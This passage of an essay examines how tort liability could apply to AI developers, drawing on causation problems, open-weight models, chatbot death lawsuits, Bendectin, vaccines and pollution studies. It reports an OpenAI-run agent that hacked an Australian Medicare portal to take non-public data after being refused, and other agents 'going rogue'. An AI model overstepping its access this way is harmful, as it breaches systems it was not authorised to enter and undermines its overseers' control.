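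Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability for all misuse would be absurd. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner later hacks into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. Hardly anyone would expect the developer to pay for that. Courts have also refused to treat gun sales as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make sellers strictly liable, and car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the nuclear industry has a stricter rule, under which operators stay liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate. That rule is closer to negligence than to strict liability, since it depends on how good the security was.

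Ramakrishnan would still hold developers liable in some cases. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Andrew Ng among others, that liability should apply only to particular applications and never to the general-purpose model underneath. Under negligence, a developer that released a model without reasonable safeguards could owe damages to the victims of a hacker who used it.

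Causation is also harder to prove when several companies offer similar models. Suppose three companies offer models that are equally good at finding weaknesses in a hospital's network. If the hospital proves that an attacker used the first model, its developer may argue that the attacker would otherwise have used the second or third. Each of the other companies could make the same argument. A judge might reject it, but the usual test is whether the injury would have happened anyway, and that could be true more often as the number of similar models grows.

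### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and change it, for example by training away its refusals to help with crimes. A developer can record what users do with a model it keeps on its own servers, but it usually has no record of what people do with copies they have downloaded.

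Ramakrishnan argues that liability can reward the riskier kind of release. Suppose victims could prove which model caused the harm in half of cases if it ran on the developer's servers, but in only one case in twenty if its weights were public. With a 5% risk of a $10 billion harm, the developer's expected liability is $250 million if it keeps the model on its servers. If publishing the weights doubles the risk to 10%, its expected liability still falls to $50 million.

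Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles untraceable harms better than strict liability, because a jury can count the decision to publish the weights against the developer. That helps in cases that reach a jury, but only one victim in twenty is assumed to be able to prove which model was used. Negligence would do better only if judges also required less proof of causation from victims with strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan expects many judges to do so.

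Modified models raise the question of who should pay for the harm they cause. In another of his examples, a university takes a copy of a developer's model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and it misdiagnoses a patient. The university should probably pay, but the developer shouldn't unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Courts follow a similar rule for component parts. The maker of a valve that isn't defective generally doesn't pay when another company builds it into a dangerous machine, partly because the maker could not insure against everything others might do with its valves.

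A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a valve, so the case for such a limit is stronger. But the limit would greatly weaken the incentive if it also covered cases where people deliberately remove safeguards. Removing safeguards is one of the most predictable things anyone will do with an open model, and a developer can test for it by trying it before release.

Making developers pay for every misuse of an open model would also put some benefits at risk. Ramakrishnan notes that open models let outside researchers study safety and may help people defend their networks. And some developers would be hard to collect from. An American court could order a Chinese developer to pay, but the victims might never receive the money. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's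 newest model within a year and a half.

### Several companies, or everyone at once

An AI product often has several companies behind it. One trains the model, another adapts it for banks, a third builds the customer-service agent, and a bank puts the agent on its website. Suppose the agent gives a thief a customer's details, and the evidence suggests a 40% chance that the fault was in the original model, 35% that it came from the adaptation and 25% from the agent software. One of these companies made the mistake, but the customer can't show that any particular one was more likely than not to have made it.

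California's highest court dealt with a simpler case in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. The AI customer would want the same rule, but both hunters had been careless, while perhaps only one company in the AI chain was.

Some harms have no particular victim. Tort law compensates people for injuries, lost property and a few other kinds of loss. If AI systems flood an election with false stories, voters are worse off, but no voter can easily show a loss that a court would measure. Van der Merwe and colleagues think regulation suits such harms better. Small losses are also hard to recover. If ten million people each lose $20 to an AI-run scam, the total is $200 million, but almost nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. A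 class action can combine their claims, but somebody still has to find out whose model ran the scam.

Weil agrees that election interference is unlikely to lead to a successful claim. He also gives the example of a laboratory that publishes details of how it trained its model. Weaker competitors catch up, and the leading laboratories respond by moving faster and taking less care. The first laboratory has made an accident more likely, but its link to any later injury is so indirect that he thinks suing it would be neither feasible nor appropriate. Many advocates worried about catastrophe consider this kind of racing one of the main sources of danger, and liability does not hold anyone responsible for starting it.

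### Legal repairs

The multiplied damages that Polinsky and Shavell recommended in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998) would also correct for harms that cannot be traced to a developer. If victims can trace only one harm in twenty, those who succeed should receive twenty times their losses.

Whether multiplying damages works depends on whether the harm is many separate cases, some of which can be traced, or a single event that may not be. Suppose the $10 billion harm is a hundred thousand separate frauds of $100,000, and one victim in twenty can prove which company's system was responsible. Those five thousand people would each receive $2 million, twenty times their loss. The total is $10 billion, which a developer with $10 billion could pay. But suppose the harm is a single attack on a payments network, with a one-in-twenty chance that anyone can prove whose system did it. The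 award would have to be $200 billion. A $10 billion award would already take everything the developer has, so multiplying the damages would not make it lose more. At those odds, the developer could pay the full multiplied award only for a single harm of up to $500 million.

The court also has to know how many harms went untraced, and people rarely keep good counts of those. An award of twenty times the loss would run into the constitutional limits on punitive damages, above all the ban in *Philip Morris* on punishing a defendant for harm to people who are not parties to the lawsuit, as the untraced victims are not.

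Another remedy is proportional liability, which makes the developer pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Suppose a hundred hospitals each suffer an equally costly cyberattack, and 40 of the attacks would not have happened without a certain model, but nobody can tell which 40. Each hospital can show only a 40% chance that the model caused its loss, so under the usual rule none of them collects anything. If the number were 60, all hundred would collect in full. Under proportional liability, each hospital would receive 40% of its loss, and the developer's total payments would equal the losses it caused. Shavell recommended this approach for deterrence in 1985. American courts have mostly confined it to patients who lost a chance of recovery through a doctor's mistake.

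For AI, it is hard to estimate how many of the hundred attacks would have happened without the model. A sceptic might say 95, while someone more worried might say 30. Experts would at least be arguing about attacks that had happened, which is easier than arguing about a future catastrophe. But the hospitals would still need to know which model the attackers had used.

Market-share liability is a remedy for victims who know what kind of product hurt them but not who made it. It comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't tell which one had supplied her mother. California's highest court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would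 pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

Market-share liability was fair for DES because one company's DES was about as dangerous as another's, but AI models differ a great deal. If a developer with 10% of the market has weak safeguards, its model might be used for most of the fraud, but it would pay only 10% of the damages while its more careful competitors paid the rest. That developer would also have little incentive to improve. If it spent $100 million to halve the chance of its model causing $10 billion in harm, it would save only a tenth of the damages it prevented, so the spending would be worthwhile to it only if the initial risk was above 20%. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handgun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) partly because guns, unlike DES, are not interchangeable.

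Market-share liability might suit a narrower group of defendants, such as the developers of models that failed the same safety test. Ramakrishnan considers asbestos litigation much more important in practice, because courts greatly relaxed the proof of causation required of cancer patients who had worked around several companies' products. Legislatures could also shift the burden of proof. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to what its system did. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

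### The lawsuits so far

Most of the damages suits that have reached American courts involve harms that are easy to trace to a developer. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of them. The company argued, among other things, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

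In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week so that it could launch a day before Google. If so, the family may have to show that the missing tests would have made a difference. OpenAI's answer, filed three months later, said that Raine already had a mental illness. The dispute is about whether he would have died anyway, not which company's chatbot he used, and jurors can at least read his conversations with the chatbot.

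In two later cases, the alleged harm also came through one person's conversations with one named product. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

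A third party can sometimes trace a harm to a developer in the same way. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of the son who killed her. He had left a record of his conversations, which a professional thief would be more careful to avoid.

The number of suits has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted thirteen new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, five from private plaintiffs and eight from state attorneys general. California has coordinated many of the earlier private suits in one proceeding. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they weren't. That should require less proof of what caused any one injury, since it concerns what the company told the public.

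The litigation has been slow. Fifteen months after the Raines sued OpenAI, families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a tort case often takes several years, and sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. Most viable claims settle before then, so other developers learn little about the law from them. A developer that releases a new model every few months may have replaced the model in dispute many times before a court rules on it.

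### A government that learned from the developer

AI agents that break into computers leave much less for a victim to find. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent running inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, so it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email a day later and needed several more days to confirm the weakness.

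The agency learned of the break-in 84 days later, and only because OpenAI emailed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, so any damages would probably be small. But if the agent had done serious harm, a lawsuit would have depended largely on OpenAI's own logs and its decision to tell the agency.

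In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. An open model running on the attacker's computer sends no records to its developer. With resold access, the developer may have records, but they lead to someone else's account.

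The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kind, and that good security would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. A developer's lawyers could therefore argue that the attack would have happened without the model and that the victim should have been better protected. The two reports suggest that harm is easiest to trace to a developer when it comes from an agent under the developer's own control, and hardest when it comes from criminal misuse, which many people fear more.

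### Whether lawsuits discourage developers from looking

The Medicare case shows how much victims depend on what developers find out and disclose. Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives developers a reason to investigate and disclose less. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive, because a study showing that a product can cause cancer helps cancer patients sue. But regulators can order many of those companies to run tests. AI developers face far less regulatory pressure to test, and they know more about their systems than anyone else does, so nobody else is likely to investigate for them.

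Strict liability would make a record of known dangers less useful to victims, but Ramakrishnan considers this only a partial solution. He thinks much of the problem is evidence about who caused the harm, and strict liability gives developers more reason to avoid such evidence.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents did $50 million of damage to a company, and the company has a one-in-twenty chance of finding out who was responsible by itself. Under strict liability, telling the company would cost the developer $50 million, while staying silent would cost it $2.5 million on average. Under a negligence rule, the developer might have an even chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, which would halve those average costs to $25 million and $1.25 million. The developer would therefore save twice as much by staying silent under strict liability ($47.5 million on average)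 as under negligence ($23.75 million). A developer that expects to face this choice may also prefer not to search its logs.

The example leaves out reputation, data breach reporting law and employees' consciences, any of which might lead a company to disclose an incident. OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, according to *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026). A company that cared only about its legal exposure would be very unlikely to do this.

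But OpenAI's review followed its agents' hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, which had already drawn attention to the problem. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two of the incidents OpenAI itself rated critical became public only months after they happened. OpenAI also took about four weeks to email the Australians after recording the breach. Legal caution may explain some of that delay, or the company may simply have had many incidents to sort through. Bernard and Hendrix note that the state attorneys general cited OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident in their October lawsuits. This will not encourage other developers to be open.

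Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they fail to discover and disclose a harm, or at least to take reasonable steps to do so. In the $50 million example, the victim finds out only one time in twenty, so a developer caught staying silent would have to pay $1 billion. If outside inspectors could read the logs and raised the chance of discovery to one in two, $100 million would be enough. Inspectors would also make the other remedies in this section work better, since a court that knew which model was responsible would have much less need for multiplied damages or market shares. But they could do little about an open model running on a criminal's own computer.

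## What liability has cost makers of safe products

Courts can also hold a developer liable for a harm its system didn't cause. That should worry sceptics, who are supposed to accept liability because it costs little when the danger is small. A harmless product can still be expensive to defend, since its maker has to pay lawyers even when the claims are unsound, and juries sometimes decide wrongly. Insurers charge extra for risks they can't estimate. A maker also pays for the injuries its product causes, while much of the product's benefit may go to people who pay the maker little or nothing.

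Suppose a chatbot never injures anyone, but 1,000 people sue its developer each year over something bad that happened while they were using it. If each case costs $500,000 to defend, and juries wrongly award $2 million in one case in twenty, the developer pays $600 million a year for a product whose expected harm is zero. Making the chatbot safer wouldn't reduce the bill, which depends on how many people sue.

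### Bendectin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy, in 1956. Doctors prescribed it to 17.5 million women between 1957 and 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). From the mid-1970s, families sued the manufacturer, alleging that the drug had caused their children's birth defects. The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, stopped selling it worldwide on 9 June 1983, blaming bad publicity and the burden of litigation. Its legal costs had almost equalled the drug's annual sales before it lost a case. After reviewing the medical evidence, the FDA accepted the company's explanation in its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999).

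That evidence was unusually extensive. In *Bendectin*, Brent (1995) reviewed studies covering more than 13,000 women who took the drug and 120,000 who didn't. He had testified for the defence in four of the lawsuits, but other researchers reached the same conclusion. One team pooled 27 studies and found that babies exposed to Bendectin early in pregnancy were 0.95 times as likely to have a birth defect as other babies, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 1.04. Limb defects did not become rarer after sales stopped in 1983.

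A lawyer could still find numbers that seemed to show harm. One study of 31,564 newborns checked 58 kinds of defect and found three that were more common among babies exposed to Bendectin. Chance would produce about that many, because one comparison in twenty will look statistically significant even if the drug does nothing. Brent estimated that women had taken Bendectin in 30 million pregnancies. By coincidence alone, about 10,000 of those babies would have had limb defects and 240,000 would have had heart defects. Their families could all have truthfully told a jury that the mother took the drug and the child was born with a defect.

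A later study from Quebec linked the same combination of ingredients to major malformations, including spina bifida, according to *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy*, a 2026 review. But the review still describes the combination as having a good safety record.

Merrell Dow won most of its trials. In June 1984, just after a federal court in Ohio had chosen a jury for a large combined trial, the company offered $120 million to settle every present and future case, according to *In Re Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (1985). An appeals court ruled that the trial judge had no power to approve the group settlement the offer required. The trial went ahead in 1985, and the jury found that Bendectin had not caused the birth defects. Two years later a jury in Washington, D.C., awarded one family $95 million, which an appeals court later threw out. At the time of that verdict, Merrell Dow said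 it had won 13 of 17 trials, according to Pink Sheet's *Bendectin $95 Mil. Judgment Against Merrell Dow in D.C. Federal Court*. According to the publisher's summary of Sanders's book *Bendectin on Trial*, no one collected any damages in twenty years.

The courts eventually reached the right result, but the drug disappeared anyway. Merrell Dow finally owed close to zero in damages, but it had been willing to pay $120 million to be rid of the risk. After the withdrawal, hospital admissions for the most severe form of pregnancy sickness doubled in the United States, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports a threefold rise between 1983 and 1988, and no such trend in Canada, where the drug stayed on sale. The timing doesn't prove that the withdrawal caused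 the rise, but the comparison with Canada makes it likely. The FDA approved the same combination again in April 2013, thirty years after what AP (2013) called a false alarm.

American courts have since become better at handling such cases. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Bendectin case, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that expert testimony is scientifically reliable before a jury hears it. An appeals court applied the test in 1995 and dismissed the families' claims. But judges can only assess reliability well if good studies exist, and there aren't dozens of them on how chatbots affect their users.

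The problem of coincidence will be just as serious for AI. If a chatbot has 500 million users and their suicide rate is roughly the world average of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 45,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect. Conversation logs show what the chatbot said, but not whether the person would have died anyway.

Replacing strict liability with negligence wouldn't have kept Bendectin on the market. The main dispute was whether the drug caused the birth defects, and the families had to prove that under either rule.

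### The whooping-cough vaccine

Children used to receive the whooping-cough vaccine in a combined injection called DTP. It often caused fever and occasionally a seizure, and many parents feared it could also cause permanent brain damage. A television documentary spread that fear in 1982. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), DTP manufacturers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, there were shortages. A dose had cost well under a dollar at the start of the decade. By 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 and attributed $8 of that to liability.

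Whether $8 was too much depended on how often the vaccine caused brain damage, which experts disputed. A large British study had estimated in 1981 that about one dose in 310,000 left a child with lasting brain damage. If that was right, $8 a dose would have provided about $2.5 million for each injured child, a plausible cost for a lifetime of care. Later research undermined the estimate. In 2006 Australian researchers tested 14 patients whose brain damage had seemed to be caused by the vaccine and found that 11 had a genetic mutation linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

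The manufacturers therefore paid for a risk that may hardly have existed, and most of them left the market decades before researchers found this out. Liability is supposed to spare lawmakers from having to agree on the size of a risk beforehand, but it only does so if courts can tell afterwards whether the product caused the harm.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families must first apply to a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If an injury is listed in an official table and appears soon enough after the injection, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. Families unhappy with the result can still sue, for example over a contaminated batch, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't argue that the manufacturer should have designed the vaccine differently.

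Ramakrishnan cites research by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits this protection with reviving the vaccine market and vaccine research. But the tax doesn't depend on how careful the manufacturer was, so it gives manufacturers little reason to make vaccines safer. That is easier to accept when they also have to satisfy the FDA before selling a vaccine. An AI developer with the same protection and no equivalent of the FDA would have much less reason to be careful. Lawmakers also had to decide which injuries to list in the table, and doing the same for AI would bring back the disagreement that liability was meant to avoid.

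### Studies of liability and innovation

Famous disasters are a poor guide to what liability usually does, because few people write about the products that liability improved or didn't affect. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore looked at American manufacturing more broadly in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They used insurance data from the early 1980s to estimate expected liability costs, and compared these with companies' research spending and new product launches.

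At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more innovation, but at very high levels they went with less. For the average company, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The increase was mainly in research on products rather than manufacturing processes, which fits with companies redesigning products to make them safer. However, the study compared companies whose liability costs differed for many reasons, and companies with risky products might have done more research anyway. More research spending also does not mean that customers were better off.

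In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case that was closer to an experiment. Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. At about the same time, silicone makers faced many lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

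Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with those for other medical devices, before and after the suits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own inventions in plastics did not fall noticeably, presumably because implants had been a tiny part of their business. Patents are only a rough measure of useful invention, and this was one shock to one industry. But the finding is a serious warning, because the companies that cut back on inventing were not the ones patients had started suing. Congress protected material suppliers from most such suits in 1998.

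*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), an earlier paper by Galasso and Luo, suggests that liability can also encourage innovation. When American states limited doctors' liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where patients sued most often. Doctors who fear lawsuits will probably pay more for equipment that prevents mistakes.

These results fit together fairly well if the size of the liability matters relative to what the product earns. Lederle estimated its liability at 200 times its sales. DuPont made five cents on a part that could lead to a lawsuit, so it had good reason to stop selling it. A frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue is in a better position than either, at least for ordinary accidents. But it might earn only a few dollars from a small hospital that uses its model to check prescriptions, and it could easily decide that serving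 the hospital isn't worth the risk.

### The case against AI lawsuits

In the middle of the twentieth century, American judges and scholars expanded product liability in the hope that companies would compete to make safer goods. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later advised the Trump White House, judged the result a failure in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. He says that malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, that insurance costs almost shut down daycare centres, and that towns removed diving boards from their swimming pools. He sees the same hope in today's arguments for AI liability.

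Ball's main example of a court getting it wrong is less convincing. Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. A jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million, and other Roundup suits have cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion. Ball writes that American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all consider Roundup unlikely to cause cancer. But the WHO's cancer research agency classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The case shows how expensive a disputed risk can become, but it isn't a clear case of a court punishing the maker of a safe product.

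The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*. It expects that only the largest AI companies will be able to afford the lawyers. It also claims that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system goes to lawyers and administration instead of to injured people. That looks too high, since even the US Chamber of Commerce, which has campaigned against lawsuits for decades, put the figure at about 47 cents in a 2022 report.

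Even 47 cents is a lot. Legal costs also help dangerous developers, because someone with a $20,000 loss won't sue if the case would cost $100,000. They therefore raise the bill for harmless products and lower it for harmful ones, so a developer's costs track danger less closely than supporters of liability assume. Mistaken verdicts have a similar effect, because a careful developer gains less from its care if it is likely to lose in court anyway.

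The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks AI companies should sometimes be liable for false statements their systems make about people, but he accepts part of this objection. He writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *“Large Libel Models” Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that once courts allow such claims, many more will follow, "sound or not".

But people would still be injured without liability. If an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account and its developer owes nothing, the stranger bears the loss, although the developer was far better able to prevent it. Damages for a real injury only move that loss from one person to another. The additional losses to society from liability are the lawyers' time, the courts' mistakes and the useful products that never appear.

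Lawmakers could reduce those costs without abolishing liability. Ball himself suggests in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that companies that follow agreed best practices could be protected from lawsuits. A start-up that thought it had a better method could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. Ramakrishnan points out that judges in negligence cases can already dismiss weak claims early, by ruling that the company owed no duty to the plaintiff or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Ball's proposal would give developers more certainty, but someone would have to write the list of best practices, and the proposal would protect developers from liability for dangers the list missed.

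### Benefits that go to other people

Weil says in his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true if the developer receives all the benefits. The table shows three hypothetical products whose developers receive only part of the benefits.

| Product | Developer's profit before damages | Benefit to others | Expected harm | Would the developer release it under strict liability? | Is society better off with it? |
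|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | $500 million | $2 billion | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| Free health chatbot | $50 million | $2 billion | $500 million | No | Yes |
| Agent that can break into networks | $500 million | $2 billion | $5 billion | No | No |

Strict liability leads to the wrong decision only for the health chatbot, whose expected harm is larger than the developer's profit but smaller than the total benefit. Most of the coding assistant's benefits also go to people other than its developer, but its harm is so small that this doesn't matter. So the objection is weak for products that do very little harm for each dollar they earn, but strong for free or cheap products with very many users, as the DTP vaccine was.

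Self-driving cars could be another example. R Street says they are already about ten times safer than human drivers. If the cars kill ten people where human drivers would have killed 100, a strictly liable manufacturer owes $100 million, at $10 million a death, and receives nothing directly for the 90 lives saved. The manufacturer could recover some of that value by charging a higher price, since people who no longer drive don't need insurance against their own driving. But its incentive to sell the cars would still be smaller than their benefit to society.

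A judge answered this objection in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam engine on an English road set fire to a farmer's hay. The judge said that if a machine can't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that liability also changes which products companies make. Selling to the public could bring in as much money as selling to businesses but expose a developer to many more lawsuits, because some of its users will be mentally ill. A developer might then stop selling to the public, including the people who would have gained most.

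He also worries about tools that can be used for both attack and defence. Publishing a model that finds weaknesses in software helps some criminals, but it may help even more companies repair their systems before anyone attacks them. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the extra attacks and earn nothing for the ones the model prevented.

Weil would reward such benefits directly. Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies, and he thinks excusing developers from paying for the harm they cause would be a badly targeted way to spend more, because the companies whose products did the most damage would save the most money, whether or not those products were useful. He has a point, but the free health chatbot would need more than $450 million in subsidies, and an official would have to know that its benefits were worth the money.

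The government could instead pay victims after they are harmed. Ramakrishnan thinks that would amount to a public compensation scheme for injuries caused by AI. He sees no good reason to make people prove a tort claim before they can use the scheme, and doubts that it should cover only AI. The vaccine fund shows that Congress can build such a scheme for one well-defined product. General-purpose AI would be much harder to cover, because there is no short list of the ways it can hurt people.

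### Customers and strangers

The people who sued over Bendectin, DTP and jaw implants were patients or their families. Liability may do less good in such cases, because customers can avoid a product with a bad reputation even if nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that market pressure and safety regulation already provide most of the incentive to make many widely sold products safe, so the benefits of lawsuits may not justify the legal costs. That argument doesn't apply to people who aren't a developer's customers, because they can't put market pressure on it.

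Contracts don't help strangers much either. Ball proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each business customer, in which the developer accepts more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. The contracts could promise compensation to other people, and the scheme would protect participating developers from tort claims. But strangers take no part in the negotiation, and Ball accepts that his scheme probably wouldn't cover catastrophes.

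Mistaken verdicts are probably less common when the victims are strangers. Birth defects occur without any drug, so a jury can easily blame the wrong cause. If money disappears from a bank account, somebody took it, and the hard part is finding out whose system was involved. Most mistakes about that let the responsible developer escape liability. The danger is that victims will sue the richest AI companies, and each company will have to pay lawyers to show that its system wasn't responsible.

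Rhode Island's 2025 bill would have kept these costs fairly low by requiring plaintiffs to show that the AI system had behaved wrongfully by human standards, so an unlucky coincidence alone wouldn't have been enough for liability.

Awards for near misses would make juries' mistakes much more expensive. Suppose a developer's system is safe, but a jury has a one-in-200 chance each year of wrongly deciding that it nearly caused a catastrophe and awarding $20 billion. If the developer could pay, its expected cost would be $100 million a year. The constitutional limits on punitive damages would protect it from most of that cost, but they would also protect a developer whose system really had nearly caused a catastrophe.

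## Whether liability has restrained dangerous industries

Legal costs and lost products would be easier to accept if liability made dangerous companies more careful. It is hard to tell whether it does, because dangerous companies get sued more often than safe ones, so a simple comparison would make lawsuits appear to cause accidents. Economists learn more when a new law or court ruling changes the liability of some companies but not of similar ones. Some of the best examples come from chemical plants and oil wells.

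### When parent companies stopped paying

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after buried chemical waste forced about 900 people from their homes at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. The law makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average, which can exceed the value of the company that ran it.

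Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the government could then make that company's parent pay. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. Others did so only if the parent had abused the corporate structure, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, though a parent that ran the polluting plant itself was still liable. The ruling gave parents in regions that had used those tests a protection that parents elsewhere already had.

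Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and they compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents.

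The ruling should not have affected plants with no parent company, and their releases did not rise. The affected plants did not produce more or hire more people, but they did cut back on prevention, reporting waste-reducing changes to their production processes 16–35% less often. Investors seem to have expected parents to save money, since the shares of the most affected parents rose roughly 1% around the Supreme Court hearing, though not when the decision came out.

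The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit scores. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this, because a parent's liability protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. Parents closer to financial distress also responded about three times as strongly as healthier ones, although Akey and Appel warn that the plants in these smaller comparisons differed in other ways.

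The percentages are rough. Plants report their own releases, and nearly 85% of the records showed no ground releases, so the average depends partly on how economists treat the zeros. But the rise was similar, at 7.5–9.6%, among plants that had already been releasing waste into the ground. Other waste rules stayed in force, and each subsidiary could still lose everything it owned, so the study measures the effect of weakening liability somewhat. Removing it entirely could have a much larger effect.

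A later court ruling, in 2008, moved liability in the opposite direction by making it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that lenders then charged more, and that companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals covered by the ruling cut their pollution.

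### When Texas drillers had to post bonds

The owner of an old oil or gas well is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak into the groundwater. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state inherits it as an orphan well. The economist Judson Boomhower estimates that each orphan well does roughly $120,000 of harm, mostly from the risk of polluted groundwater. By comparison, the smallest fifth of Texas producers each had less than $27,000 a year in revenue.

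In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond. Under a typical bond, an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer fails to clean up its sites, and charges the producer according to its finances and safety record. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when its annual licence came up for renewal.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares producers that already had bonds with producers that did not yet need them. The staggered dates were useful for this because the state had assigned them and producers couldn't change them. The paper also uses Louisiana, which had no such change, as a check. The table gives its estimates of how many producers active before 1997 left the industry.

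| Producers by size | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
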